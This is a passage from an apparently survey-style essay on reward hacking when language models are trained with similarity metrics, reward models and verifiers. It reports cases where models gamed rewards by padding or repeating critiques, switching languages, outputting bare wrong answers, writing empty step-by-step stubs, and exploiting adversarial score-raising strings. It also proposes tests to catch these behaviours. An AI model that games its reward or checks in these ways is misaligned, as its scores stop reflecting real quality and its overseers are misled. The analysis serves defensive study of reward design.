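This result shows only that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training will lead to it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open whether a hackable reward can be safe under limited optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which assumes that the score correlates with quality for the policy at the start of training. The scorer then counts as hackable only if the policy with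 the highest possible score is worse than the starting one.

BLEU with good references might pass that test, since an exact copy of the reference gets the highest possible score. But the policy can't see the reference, so on a new prompt it can only guess what the reference contains. Many of the exploits below raise the score without a good guess.

### Padding

Adding material to an output can't lower its recall. Suppose a reference makes ten points.

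| Output | Points made | Points that match the reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Padded | 40 | 9 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

GRPO would reinforce the short output if the reward were F1, but with recall it would reinforce the padded one, which has 31 points that the reference lacks.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, while training a model that critiques two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. With only two options, a model can often be right by chance, so they added a reward for how closely its critique resembled a human's critique of the same answers. Another language model extracted the arguments from the model's critique and the human's, then worked out how many they shared.

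Before training, they tested several versions of this scorer on 49 critiques that they had labelled as right or wrong. With Gemini-2.5-Pro comparing the arguments, recall classified 46 of the 49 correctly, F1 classified 42, and precision 39. No other method they tried did better than recall. But when they trained with recall, the model learned to write too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. They give no figures for either change, but this is still a clear example of a scorer that did best on a fixed set of outputs and failed as a reward.

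Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which is the usual remedy. F1 makes padding less profitable, but it doesn't make it unprofitable. Adding one more point to an output increases the top of the fraction by twice the chance that the point matches, and the bottom by 1:

F1 = 2 × matches / (points in output + points in reference)

The extra point therefore raises F1, on average, whenever its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. For the short output above, any guess with better than a one-in-three chance is worth adding. When F1 is lower, even less likely guesses are worth adding. ROUGE-L applies the same formula to words, and human-written summaries of the same document score only about 0.25 to 0.29 against one another. At that level, an extra word raises the score on average if it has roughly a one-in-seven chance of extending the match.

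Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if F1 was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, which leaves more room for padding than using F1 itself as the reward. If the reference has ten points and an output matches nine of them, the output could make 25 points, 16 of them unmatched, and still get the full reward, since its F1 would be 0.51.

Padding also occurs outside critiques. Jiang and colleagues' model padded its answers when they rewarded the raw share of keywords present. RefAlign's recall-based reward corrects only very slightly for length.

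### Repetition

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models trained with F1 as the similarity reward did better after one pass through the training data than models rewarded only for the verdict. But in longer runs, the model learned to write the same critique over and over. Its responses became excessively long, the similarity reward rose implausibly, and the verdicts got worse.

They don't explain how repetition raised the score, but it could have diluted the errors. Suppose an output makes ten points, five of which match a ten-point reference. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, just too low for a reward. If the output states each of the five matching points three times, and the comparing model counts every copy, then 15 of its 20 points match. Precision rises to 0.75, recall stays at 0.5, and F1 reaches 0.60, which earns the full reward. The learned model they used to predict the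 similarity reward where no human critique was available may also have caused some of the trouble.

Their solution was to tell the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first. This relies on the model recognising reworded repeats, and a policy under pressure to repeat itself could learn to avoid the check by changing the wording. They report no test of how well the check works.

Scorers that count words can deal with exact repetition by arithmetic. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, use GRPO to get a model to reproduce a text, in order to find out whether the text was in its training data. To discourage repetition, their n-gram reward counts each n-gram only once, however often the output contains it:

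reward = number of different reference n-grams found in the output / number of different n-grams in the reference

Repeating a phrase doesn't raise this score, but it doesn't lower it either, because the formula divides only by the size of the reference. The other two rewards also divide only by reference size, one using single tokens and the other using the longest common subsequence. All three measure recall, so padding with new text can still raise them. That may be acceptable when the aim is to recover a text, but a reward for good writing also needs to penalise the extra material.

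BLEU penalises repetition through its clipped precision. Chang and colleagues measured how often phrases of one to four words recurred in their models' answers, and the results mostly look harmless.

| Starting model | SFT | GRPO, reward model | GRPO, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% (947 tokens) | 13.2% (554) | 15.5% (686) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% (1,260) | 15.9% (701) | 19.5% (922) |
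| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% (675) | 16.0% (764) | 18.9% (578) |

(The percentages are repetition rates, and the average length of the answers is in brackets.)

Longer texts tend to repeat more phrases, and for both Qwen models the repetition rates follow the lengths exactly. Llama's BLEU-trained answers, however, are the shortest of the three and also the most repetitive. Length can't explain this difference, though it is small and the model's benchmark scores didn't drop.

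### Outputs that don't stop

In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) encountered a related problem before training anything. They wanted IberianLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, to rewrite sentences in simpler Catalan, but it often kept writing after the simplified sentence until it reached the length limit.

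The planned reward was SARI, a metric that compares the words an output adds, keeps and deletes with the changes in a reference simplification. Outputs that continued past the right stopping point often scored higher than the same outputs cut off there. The extra text could lower the score for deletion, but it also contained more phrases that happened to match the reference, which raised the scores for adding and keeping. Training on plain SARI would probably have taught the model never to stop.

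They multiplied the reward by a length factor to prevent this:

length factor = 1 if the output is at most 5 words longer than the reference, and exp(−4 × extra words / words in reference) otherwise

For a 20-word reference, an output of 25 words keeps its full reward, one of 26 words keeps 30 percent, and one of 40 words keeps 2 percent. This penalty reduced the share of outputs that triggered it from almost 50 percent to between 0 and 5 percent, and the trained models stopped producing overly long text.

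The same formula would penalise good long-form text for its length. If the reference were a 400-word report, an equally good 500-word report would lose 63 percent of its reward. The length of a good report may be less predictable than that of a good sentence simplification. The formula also does not penalise outputs that are too short.

Whether the simplifications improved is less clear. On a set of expert simplifications, SARI rose from 43.3 to 44.5 for the model trained on English data and didn't change significantly for the versions trained on Catalan and Spanish translations of that data. But SARI was also the reward, and Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues say it correlates poorly with human judgments. No people rated the results. If training had replaced one exploit with another, these scores might not reveal it.

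### Copying the source

When the task is to rewrite an existing text, a model can also score well by returning the original unchanged. The simplifications in ASSET, the dataset used for the Catalan experiments, typically change only a few words. If a reference replaces three words in a 20-word sentence, an exact copy of the original gets a ROUGE-L of 0.85 without simplifying anything. Copying is also rewarded in summarisation and editing to the extent that the references reuse the source's wording.

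Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the reward, which otherwise runs from 0 to 1, if the output is identical to the source and the reference isn't. The untrained model averaged about 0.48 on the Catalan version of ASSET, so the penalty would cancel a typical reward. But it applies only to exact copies, so a policy could avoid it by changing one word. A broader penalty for overlap with the source would catch near-copies, but it would also penalise good simplifications, which often should keep most of the source's words.

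They also removed training pairs in which the source and the reference were nearly the same. This seems the better measure, because it reduces how much reward a policy can get by copying in the first place. They don't report that any policy learned to copy, so both measures are precautions.

### The wrong language

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese. For the reward, they added a Japanese readability score to the score from BLEURT, a neural network that rates how well a text matches a reference. BLEURT served as a proxy for accuracy.

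The readability score rose while BLEURT fell. In the most extreme example, a model based on Llama-3.2-3B stopped writing Japanese and returned a simplified English sentence. That sentence scored 0.99 for readability, presumably because a text without Japanese characters has no difficult ones. A Japanese translation of the same sentence, by a model trained with the researchers' own method, scored only 0.40.

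BLEURT should have prevented this, but it scored the English sentence only 0.12 lower than the Japanese one (0.57 against 0.69), while the readability score rose by 0.59. Like the multilingual encoder in the Tibetan experiments, BLEURT penalised the wrong language too lightly to outweigh the other reward.

Another reason the readability score dominated is that GRPO adds up the rewards before dividing by the standard deviation of the total, so the reward that varies more between outputs has more influence. If two rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its own standard deviation divided by that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The first reward would then have almost no effect on training. In the translation runs, readability consistently varied more than BLEURT.

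MO-GRPO normalises the rewards separately before adding them, so two uncorrelated rewards each correlate at 0.71 with the advantage. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred a model's translations to those of the untrained model.

| Model and training | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, untrained | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
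| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen, MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama, untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

MO-GRPO stopped the fall in BLEURT for all three models. The judge's preferences are harder to interpret. MO-GRPO barely changed Qwen's BLEURT and readability, but the judge preferred the trained model in almost nine out of ten cases, so something other than the two rewards must have changed.

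If the outputs in a group are equally accurate, normalising each reward makes the noise in their accuracy scores count as much as a real difference in readability.

It also doesn't help enough when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. One model learned to write just "Answer" and a wrong number. They report that methods which treat both rewards alike, including MO-GRPO, collapse this way. Their alternative gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. With Qwen3-4B, it solved 58 percent of the problems within four attempts, compared with 22 percent when the two rewards were added.

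In the translation task, this would mean rewarding readability only above a BLEURT cut-off. The cut-off would have to fall between 0.57 and 0.69 to separate the two outputs in the example, and other sentences would need different cut-offs. A correct answer in mathematics is a much firmer condition than a high enough similarity score.

A separate language check is simpler. The script check that Zhang, Liu and colleagues used for Tibetan would have caught the English sentence. But it couldn't distinguish Catalan from Spanish, and a strict version would penalise a Japanese text for quoting an English title.

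### The right topic with the wrong facts

The tests with changed numbers and negations suggest an even more worrying exploit, in which a policy learns to write fluent, on-topic text and fill in the details at random. There seems to be no documented case of a similarity reward teaching a model to do this, but the incentive exists. The vocabulary of a topic is easy to predict, and a long text has many chances to match it, whereas a date or a dose is hard to predict and counts as a single word.

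The rule for padding also applies to guessed facts. If an answer has an F1 of 0.3, adding a guessed date with a 20 percent chance of being right raises the expected score. Saying honestly that the date is uncertain adds several words that probably match nothing in the reference. A similarity scorer doesn't penalise a false claim any more than a true one that the reference omits.

An example in the appendix of Chang and colleagues' paper shows what the result might look like. They asked three versions of Qwen2.5-7B how old the world's oldest verified living person was. All three named Kane Tanaka, but each gave a different birthday, and the fact-checking tool VeriScore could not confirm any of them. The BLEU-trained model added that she had lived through both world wars and seen many technological advances, but it never stated her age. VeriScore accepted most of the 19 claims it found in this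 answer, compared with three of the seven in the SFT model's answer.

The other two models also got the birthday wrong, so the example doesn't show that BLEU caused the error. It shows how safe, general remarks can make an answer look accurate even when a tool checks every claim. This wasn't typical of the 200 questions the example comes from, where the BLEU-trained model wrote answers about half as long as the model trained with a reward model did (125 against 234 tokens), and a larger share of its claims passed the check (64 against 56 percent).

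Adding a fact-check to the reward would address the problem directly, but it would be expensive. On the longest of the three question sets, each of the BLEU-trained model's answers contained about 50 checkable claims. At that rate, a run with 5,000 prompts and eight outputs per prompt would need around two million web searches. Chang and colleagues limited even their final evaluation to 400 questions to save money.

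A scorer trained on human ratings might be better at detecting factual errors, but *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar et al., 2023) shows that a learned metric can give high scores to some undesirable patterns even when it performs well on data like its training data. Reinforcement learning may then amplify those patterns.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Researchers ran into these problems long before GRPO. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus and colleagues trained one summarisation model to predict the reference summaries, one by reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward, and one with both objectives combined. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for relevance and readability, without knowing which model had written it.

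The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but wrote the least readable summaries. The combined model wrote the most readable and relevant summaries, and still had a higher ROUGE score than the model that only imitated the references. Switching from the combined model to the ROUGE-only model raises the score but lowers readability, which is the kind of change that makes a pair of rewards hackable.

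Later papers took into account that optimising ROUGE alone can make summaries hard to read. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used the combined objective in all its reinforcement-learning experiments to keep the summaries readable. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only model out of its comparison because that model's summaries were known to read badly despite their high ROUGE scores.

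Like the KL penalty, the combined objective keeps the policy close to text known to be fluent, in this case the references. But it also pulls the policy towards any flaws in the references, which would have mattered with XSUM's unfaithful summaries or the Reddit answers described earlier.

### Why recent BLEU training looks clean

N-gram matches are easy to exploit, so Chang and colleagues expected readers to suspect reward hacking and ran their human evaluation partly to check for it. Two co-authors rated the BLEU-trained model's answers about as highly as those of the model trained with a reward model.

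The most conspicuous habit that training produced was opening answers with a stock word. The BLEU-trained 7B model began 27 percent of its answers with "Certainly!", and the 3B model did so in 52 percent. The models trained with the reward model preferred "Sure!", at 35 percent for the 7B model and 71 percent for the 3B. Chang and colleagues deleted these openers before the comparison so that they wouldn't bias the two annotators. That was sensible for judging the rest of the answer, but it hid a habit that readers of the real outputs would have noticed.

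They doubt that "Certainly!" is reward hacking, because it appears in fewer than 1 percent of the references and so rarely produces a match. They suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency that Qwen already had. This is plausible because the untrained model often ignored the request, and an output that starts with "Certainly!" is probably more likely to answer it. GRPO would then reinforce the opener along with the rest of the answer, and a single unmatched word lowers BLEU too little to discourage it.

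Earlier attempts to train on BLEU had failed, and Chang and colleagues attribute their own success to stronger starting models, good references and better training algorithms. A strong starting model should help with readability, the main problem in 2017, because nearly everything it samples is fluent. But the models that padded their critiques and abandoned Japanese were also modern language models trained with GRPO, so neither a strong starting model nor GRPO is enough to prevent hacking.

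BLEU's formula may deserve more of the credit. The rewards that went wrong all offered an easy way to score higher, such as adding critiques or avoiding difficult characters. BLEU blocks the easiest shortcuts because precision penalises padding, clipping limits the credit for repeated phrases, and the brevity penalty lowers the scores of very short answers. The remaining way to score higher is to match more of the reference's phrases in an answer of roughly the right length, which is hard to do without answering the question.

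Training was also short, at 1,250 steps, and Chang and colleagues say that they didn't fully explore longer training. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that high reward usually accompanies real quality early on, but no longer does once strong optimisation has pushed the policy towards unfamiliar outputs. The critique-writing model fits this pattern, since F1 improved it at first and repetition appeared only in longer runs. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments outside language modelling in which true performance rose with the reward for a while and then suddenly collapsed. A BLEU run with no visible reward hacking after 1,250 steps might therefore still develop it by 10,000.

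The 512-token limit on each output may also have helped by capping how much a policy could gain from writing more. The evidence is mixed. Without the limit at test time, the BLEU-trained Qwen models wrote longer answers than those trained with the reward model, but the BLEU-trained Llama wrote shorter ones.

The KL penalty is the least convincing explanation. Chang and colleagues don't list a value for β in their training settings, so it is unclear whether they used a penalty or how strong it was. The objectives in the critique and translation papers both contain a KL term, but their models still exploited the rewards. RefAlign improved its model without a KL penalty, at least in training runs of ordinary length.

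Exploitation may also have gone unnoticed because nobody has looked hard enough. The benchmark scores come from a language model that may share some of the policy's faults, and the human evaluation covered only 120 of the BLEU-trained model's answers. If one answer in a hundred had a serious flaw that BLEU rewarded, there would be a 30 percent chance that none of the 120 had it. Even if one or two did, the annotators would probably have taken them for ordinary mistakes.

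## What a reward signal needs before it can be trusted

A clean-looking sample of outputs is weak evidence that a scorer is safe to train on. The failures described so far suggest six properties to look for, each of which a developer can test.

### Six properties and their tests

1. The scorer's ranking still holds for outputs that optimisation has found. Train a policy on the scorer for a few hundred steps and have readers choose the better of two outputs for the same prompt. The scorer should agree with them about as often as it did before training.
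2. Harmless rewording leaves the score almost unchanged. Have a language model reword some outputs, check that the meaning has survived, and score both versions.
3. A small but decisive error lowers the score. Delete a "not" or change a dose in a good output. The damaged version should score below a correct version in different words.
4. Padding and repetition don't raise the score. Add a paragraph of general remarks, or repeat a few sentences, and score the output again.
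5. The scorer can separate outputs of nearly equal quality. Sample eight outputs to one prompt from the policy itself, have readers rank them, and compare the two rankings.
6. An independent measure decides whether training has worked. Choose it before training starts, and check that it doesn't use the reward's formula, references or judge.

Whether a change in score is small depends on how GRPO uses the scores. If rewording an output shifts its score by 0.05 and the scores in a typical group have a standard deviation of 0.02, training can reinforce one output over another because of wording alone.

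The following table rates the similarity scorers. E marks ratings based on experiments or human judgments, and R marks ratings based on the formula or on worked examples.

| Property | Shared words | Embeddings | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking survives optimisation | Mixed: ROUGE failed, short BLEU runs looked clean (E) | Unclear: only short runs (E) | Fairly good for patches and solution steps (E), unknown for prose |
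| Ignores rewording | Poor (E) | Partial (E) | Poor for words, partial for embedded sentences (R) |
| Penalises a decisive error | Poor (R) | Poor (E) | Poor (R) |
| Doesn't reward padding or repetition | Good for BLEU (R), poor for recall (E) | Poor for BERTScore recall, unknown for whole-text vectors (R) | Good with gap penalties, poor without (R) |
| Separates near-equal outputs | Poor (E) | Poor for BERTScore (E), unknown for whole-text vectors | Weak (E) |
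| Independent measure of success | Partly: mostly language-model judges (E) | Partly: mostly language-model judges (E) | Good for code and mathematics (E) |

An R doesn't always mean more doubt than an E. We can calculate exactly how little a missing "not" lowers ROUGE-L, but not how often such an error decides the ranking in a real group, which nobody seems to have measured.

### A rewording test after training

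Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran several tests of this kind on process reward models, which are neural networks that score each step of a solution without a reference. They first edited existing mathematics solutions or the accompanying questions, and measured the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen scorer (7B) | Skywork scorer (7B) |
|---|---|---|
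| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Same content in more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| New numbers in the question, old solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Both scorers did far better here than the encoders in Frias's audit, where a changed quantity usually lowered the score less than a faithful rewording did. The weakest result is Skywork's small penalty for false assumptions. (The paper's text says that Skywork reliably penalises unrelated questions and that Qwen largely fails to, but the averages point the other way.)

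Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, with rewards from a smaller Skywork scorer. On problems from a later year, the mean reward rose from 0.246 to 0.641 during training. When they reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the mean dropped to 0.472.

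Of the 0.395 gain, 0.169, or 43 percent, depended on wording. The rest remained after rewording, but accuracy on the training problems stayed below 4 percent throughout, so it didn't come from better mathematics either. Rewording keeps a solution's overall structure, which may explain part of the remaining gain.

Rewording lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on the fixed set of solutions, an eighth of the drop after training. The comparison isn't exact, because the 0.02 figure comes from the larger scorer and Tiwari and colleagues report no scores for reworded solutions by the untrained model. Still, a scorer that passes a rewording test before training should be tested again on the trained policy's outputs.

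The test doesn't catch everything. The Qwen scorer looks for the first mistake, and a solution's score is that of its worst step. The policy trained on it learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so it received the full reward while accuracy fell to zero. A reworded version would presumably have scored just as well, and only the check against the known answers revealed the failure.

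Tiwari and colleagues also searched for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings they found typically consisted of connectives such as "therefore" and formatting marks. Adding one 100-token string to eight solutions that the search hadn't used raised the small Skywork scorer's average from 0.305 to 0.924. The best string for the larger Skywork scorer raised its average only from 0.320 to 0.389. A padding test that uses a few hand-written paragraphs could easily miss such strings. Developers could run a similar search on a similarity scorer, but they would need to look for one addition that works across many prompts, because a search on a single prompt would find the reference.

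### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Programs that check answers avoid most problems with wording, but they can make other mistakes. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a task in which a small language model replaces a sequence of digits according to given rules. An answer is correct only if every digit is right, but the verifier checks just the last two. Each prompt includes a hint with the right final digits and wrong digits before them, so a model can pass the check by copying the hint.

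In one experiment, a model was first fine-tuned on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent wrong answers that a verifier accepts, and 40 percent answers that it rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, as Moya and colleagues assume, then

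share correct = share accepted × (1 − share of accepted answers that are wrong)

Suppose the share of answers the scorer accepts rises from 60 to 80 percent, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30 to 50 percent. The reward has gone up by a third, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct has fallen from 42 to 40 percent.

In simpler simulations, the result depended on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When a tenth were wrong, reward and correctness rose together. When three tenths were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when half were wrong, it fell from the start. This might be another reason training on BLEU has gone better with strong starting models, which produce fewer bad answers for the scorer to overrate.

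Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't show whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. Their argument compares two cases with the same verifier. In one, all the answers it accepts are correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so training produces the same outputs and updates. Telling the cases apart requires outside knowledge of which answers are correct.

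The proof covers verifiers that give a reward of 0 or 1, but the same reasoning applies to similarity scores. BLEU gives an output the same score whether its claims are true or false, so logging the score won't show whether training is making the model less accurate. Detecting that requires an independent measure of accuracy.

To fix this, the researchers audited some of the accepted answers, checking whether they were really correct. They then adjusted each update to make the audited errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them. Audits take almost no effort in a digit task, but each audit of prose would require a careful reader. A quarter of the 40,000 outputs in one of Chang and colleagues' main runs would be 10,000 texts.

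### Reward models on long answers

Reward models don't need a reference, so they can in principle recognise a good answer that nobody anticipated. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they judge long texts, using answers that average about 3,000 tokens. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. For mathematics, it compares two.

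A Skywork reward model with only 3 billion parameters had the best score, 74.9 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 74.6 percent and Claude Opus 4 scored 74.4 percent. A scorer at this level would pick the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

Reward models seem to have trouble with hard comparisons at any length. Huang and colleagues conclude that they are much worse at judging long texts than texts of ordinary length, but the figures only modestly support this. The 22 models they list score on average about 1.5 points lower on the long texts than on RewardBench 2, an earlier benchmark with shorter answers, and seven of them score higher on the long texts.

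The labels are also uncertain. Except in mathematics, GPT-4o scored the answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the preferred one, so the benchmark mostly measures agreement with those two models. The preferred answers are longer on average (3,208 tokens against 2,741), which may help scorers that favour length.

Language models did much worse when they scored each answer separately than when they were given all the candidates and picked one. GPT-4o fell from 60.9 to 41.1 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.6 to 40.8. They often gave several answers the same score, which counts as a mistake on the benchmark. In GRPO, a tie does less harm than a wrong ranking, but it doesn't train the policy to favor the better answer.

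Huang and colleagues also tested whether scorers detect small errors. They inserted false or harmful statements into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, about one per 1,000 tokens, and put harmless or accurate statements in the same places in a second copy. GPT-4o detected fewer errors as the answers got longer, and it was worst at detecting those in the middle. An older Skywork reward model was less affected by length but was more accurate when the error came near the end. A policy trained on either scorer would be penalized less for errors in the places where that scorer tends to miss them.

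A similarity scorer would probably do no better than chance on this test if the reference contained neither of the inserted statements.

### Tournaments between outputs

If judges are better at comparing answers than at scoring them one by one, a reward can be based on comparisons. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to research reports that a model writes after searching the web. GPT-4o first wrote a rubric of five to seven criteria for each question. The policy then produced eight reports per question, and a 72-billion-parameter judge compared them using the rubric.

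In the simplest version, the program shuffles the eight reports into four pairs. The judge picks a winner from each pair, and the winners meet in new pairs until one is left. Each win is worth one point, so the champion gets 3, the runner-up 2, the two losing semi-finalists 1 each and the other four 0. The program can repeat the tournament with new pairings and add up the points. It then rescales the totals so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0, and adds a point for correct format.

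One tournament takes seven judgments and three take 21, while comparing every pair takes 28. The first pass through the data took 68 hours with three tournaments per question, 89 hours with all pairs compared, and about 11 hours with each report scored separately.

After two passes, the best tournament version scored 55.09 on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks that call for long reports, compared with 32.13 for the untrained model. Yang and colleagues report a 4.52-point improvement over the strongest alternative, but that is the gap to the all-pairs method, which scored 50.57. A method that scored each rubric item separately reached 50.71, so the improvement should be 4.38 points.

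The best version was one of ten, and each result comes from a single training run. The ten versions average 51.8, only about a point above the strongest alternatives, and four of the ten score below 50.71. Changing the number of tournaments had no consistent effect.

The judge that supplied the rewards also graded these results. When Yang and colleagues had a different model regrade the reports from the first pass, the tournament versions led by more, with the best scoring 43.06 against 35.50 for the all-pairs method. But one method that added up separate rubric scores, which had beaten all the other separate-scoring methods under the training judge, came last among the trained models under the new one. That policy had probably learned to produce what the training judge scored highly, a failure that an independent measure can expose.

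Tournaments don't fully solve the problem of near-equal outputs. If all eight reports are equally good, the judge still has to pick winners, and the rescaling usually gives one report a 1 and another a 0. Repeating the tournament averages out some of the noise, but the rescaling then stretches the remaining differences.

Rewards also can't show progress, because they only measure how a report compares with others in the same group. A tournament between eight terrible reports produces the same range of rewards as one between eight excellent ones.

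### Questions about the content

A reward can also depend on whether an output answers particular questions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From General to Targeted Rewards*, call their version ProxyReward. GPT-4o-mini wrote 9,271 prompts that call for long outputs, along with about 15 true-or-false questions for each prompt and the expected answers. To score an output, GPT-4o-mini answers the questions based on it. The reward is the share of answers that match the expected ones.

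They trained models on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs using direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. On ProxyQA, a benchmark with human-written questions, the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 32.37 to 35.07. Training it on a language model's general quality ratings lowered the score to 25.73.

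The general ratings may have failed partly because they hardly distinguished between outputs. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, they averaged 99 out of 100, while the question-based reward averaged 49, which left more room for differences. But spreading scores out isn't enough. A variant of ProxyReward based on precision instead of accuracy spread scores even further, yet the 7B model trained on it scored only 25.67.

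Rewording should have little effect on ProxyReward's score, and a wrong fact will lower the score if one of the questions covers it. Padding is a more serious problem. The expected answer to most of the questions is "true", so the reward, like recall, mainly measures how many expected points the output covers, and false claims about other matters do not lower it. The benchmark has the same form, so it would not reveal this weakness. GPT-4o-mini generates the expected answers without human review, so its mistakes become part of the target.

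### Resemblance to human writing in general

In *Align to Structure*, Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) reward a model for organising its text the way people do. One of their reward models scores surface features that make a text readable. The other detects patterns in how the parts of a text relate to one another and rewards those distinctive of human writing. The rewards apply to individual tokens, so training can reinforce one passage without reinforcing the rest of the output, which GRPO with a single score can't do. Kim and colleagues report that their models wrote better essays and better summaries of long documents than models with ordinary preference training.

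This reward still measures similarity, but to human writing as a whole, so an essay can make a different argument from any particular reference and still score well. The reward would also need a separate check on the facts, because a well-organised essay can be entirely false.

### Combining similarity with other rewards

Developers can combine a similarity score with a check that it lacks, but the way they combine the two matters a great deal. In the mathematics experiments on multi-reward hacking described earlier, Li and colleagues compared several ways of combining a reward for correct answers with one for short answers. Both rewards were either 0 or 1. The gate multiplies the correctness reward by a bonus for brevity:

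gate = correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ)

The constant λ (lambda) sets the size of the bonus. With λ at 1, the possible rewards are as follows.

| Answer | Sum | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The next table shows what happened to Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
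|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Sum | 22.0% | 9 |
| Minimum | 21.9% | 9 |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 |

Adding the correctness and brevity rewards fails because brevity is easier to achieve. A long solution that is right 60 percent of the time earns 0.6 points on average, while a bare guess always earns at least 1. Li and colleagues prove for a simplified model that GRPO then settles on the easier reward, even if the policy initially favors the harder one. Taking the minimum of the two rewards gives nothing for a long correct answer. Only an answer that is both short and correct earns a reward, and the model apparently learned that guessing was the easiest way to earn it.

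Giving brevity a smaller weight didn't reliably help. With a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for correctness, the model solved 21.3 percent of the problems. This is largely because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and two are short, the short ones get an advantage of +1.73 whether brevity is worth 0.5 points or 0.1.

Li and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming, and none of their rewards measured similarity. But the same arithmetic applies if a program or a fact-checker decides whether a report is acceptable and similarity to a reference is the extra reward.

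If the reward adds the similarity score to the result of the check, similarity alone decides the ranking whenever all the reports in a group fail the check. That can be useful, as it may have been in the experiment with medical images, but it also rewards a policy for wrong reports that resemble the reference.

If the reward is the minimum of the check's score and the ROUGE-L similarity score, similarity would almost always determine the reward for a report that passes the check, because even good texts get low ROUGE-L scores against one another. An excellent but unusual report would get very little reward.

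A gate gives no reward to a report that fails the check, however similar it is to the reference. This is the safest of the three if the check is sound, but it has a limit that the experiments with brevity don't show. When every report in a group passes, the reward is a straight-line function of similarity, so GRPO computes the same advantages as it would from similarity alone. Reducing λ doesn't change that. Similarity can therefore still penalise a good report for differing from the reference.

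It also requires a reward reliable enough to act as the check. To find one, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and choose the reward that moves the policy least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. This method chose correctness every time, because the other rewards quickly pushed the policy towards odd shortcuts. Li and colleagues note that a small movement doesn't guarantee a good reward. A similarity scorer could pass this test simply because it was too noisy to teach the policy anything.
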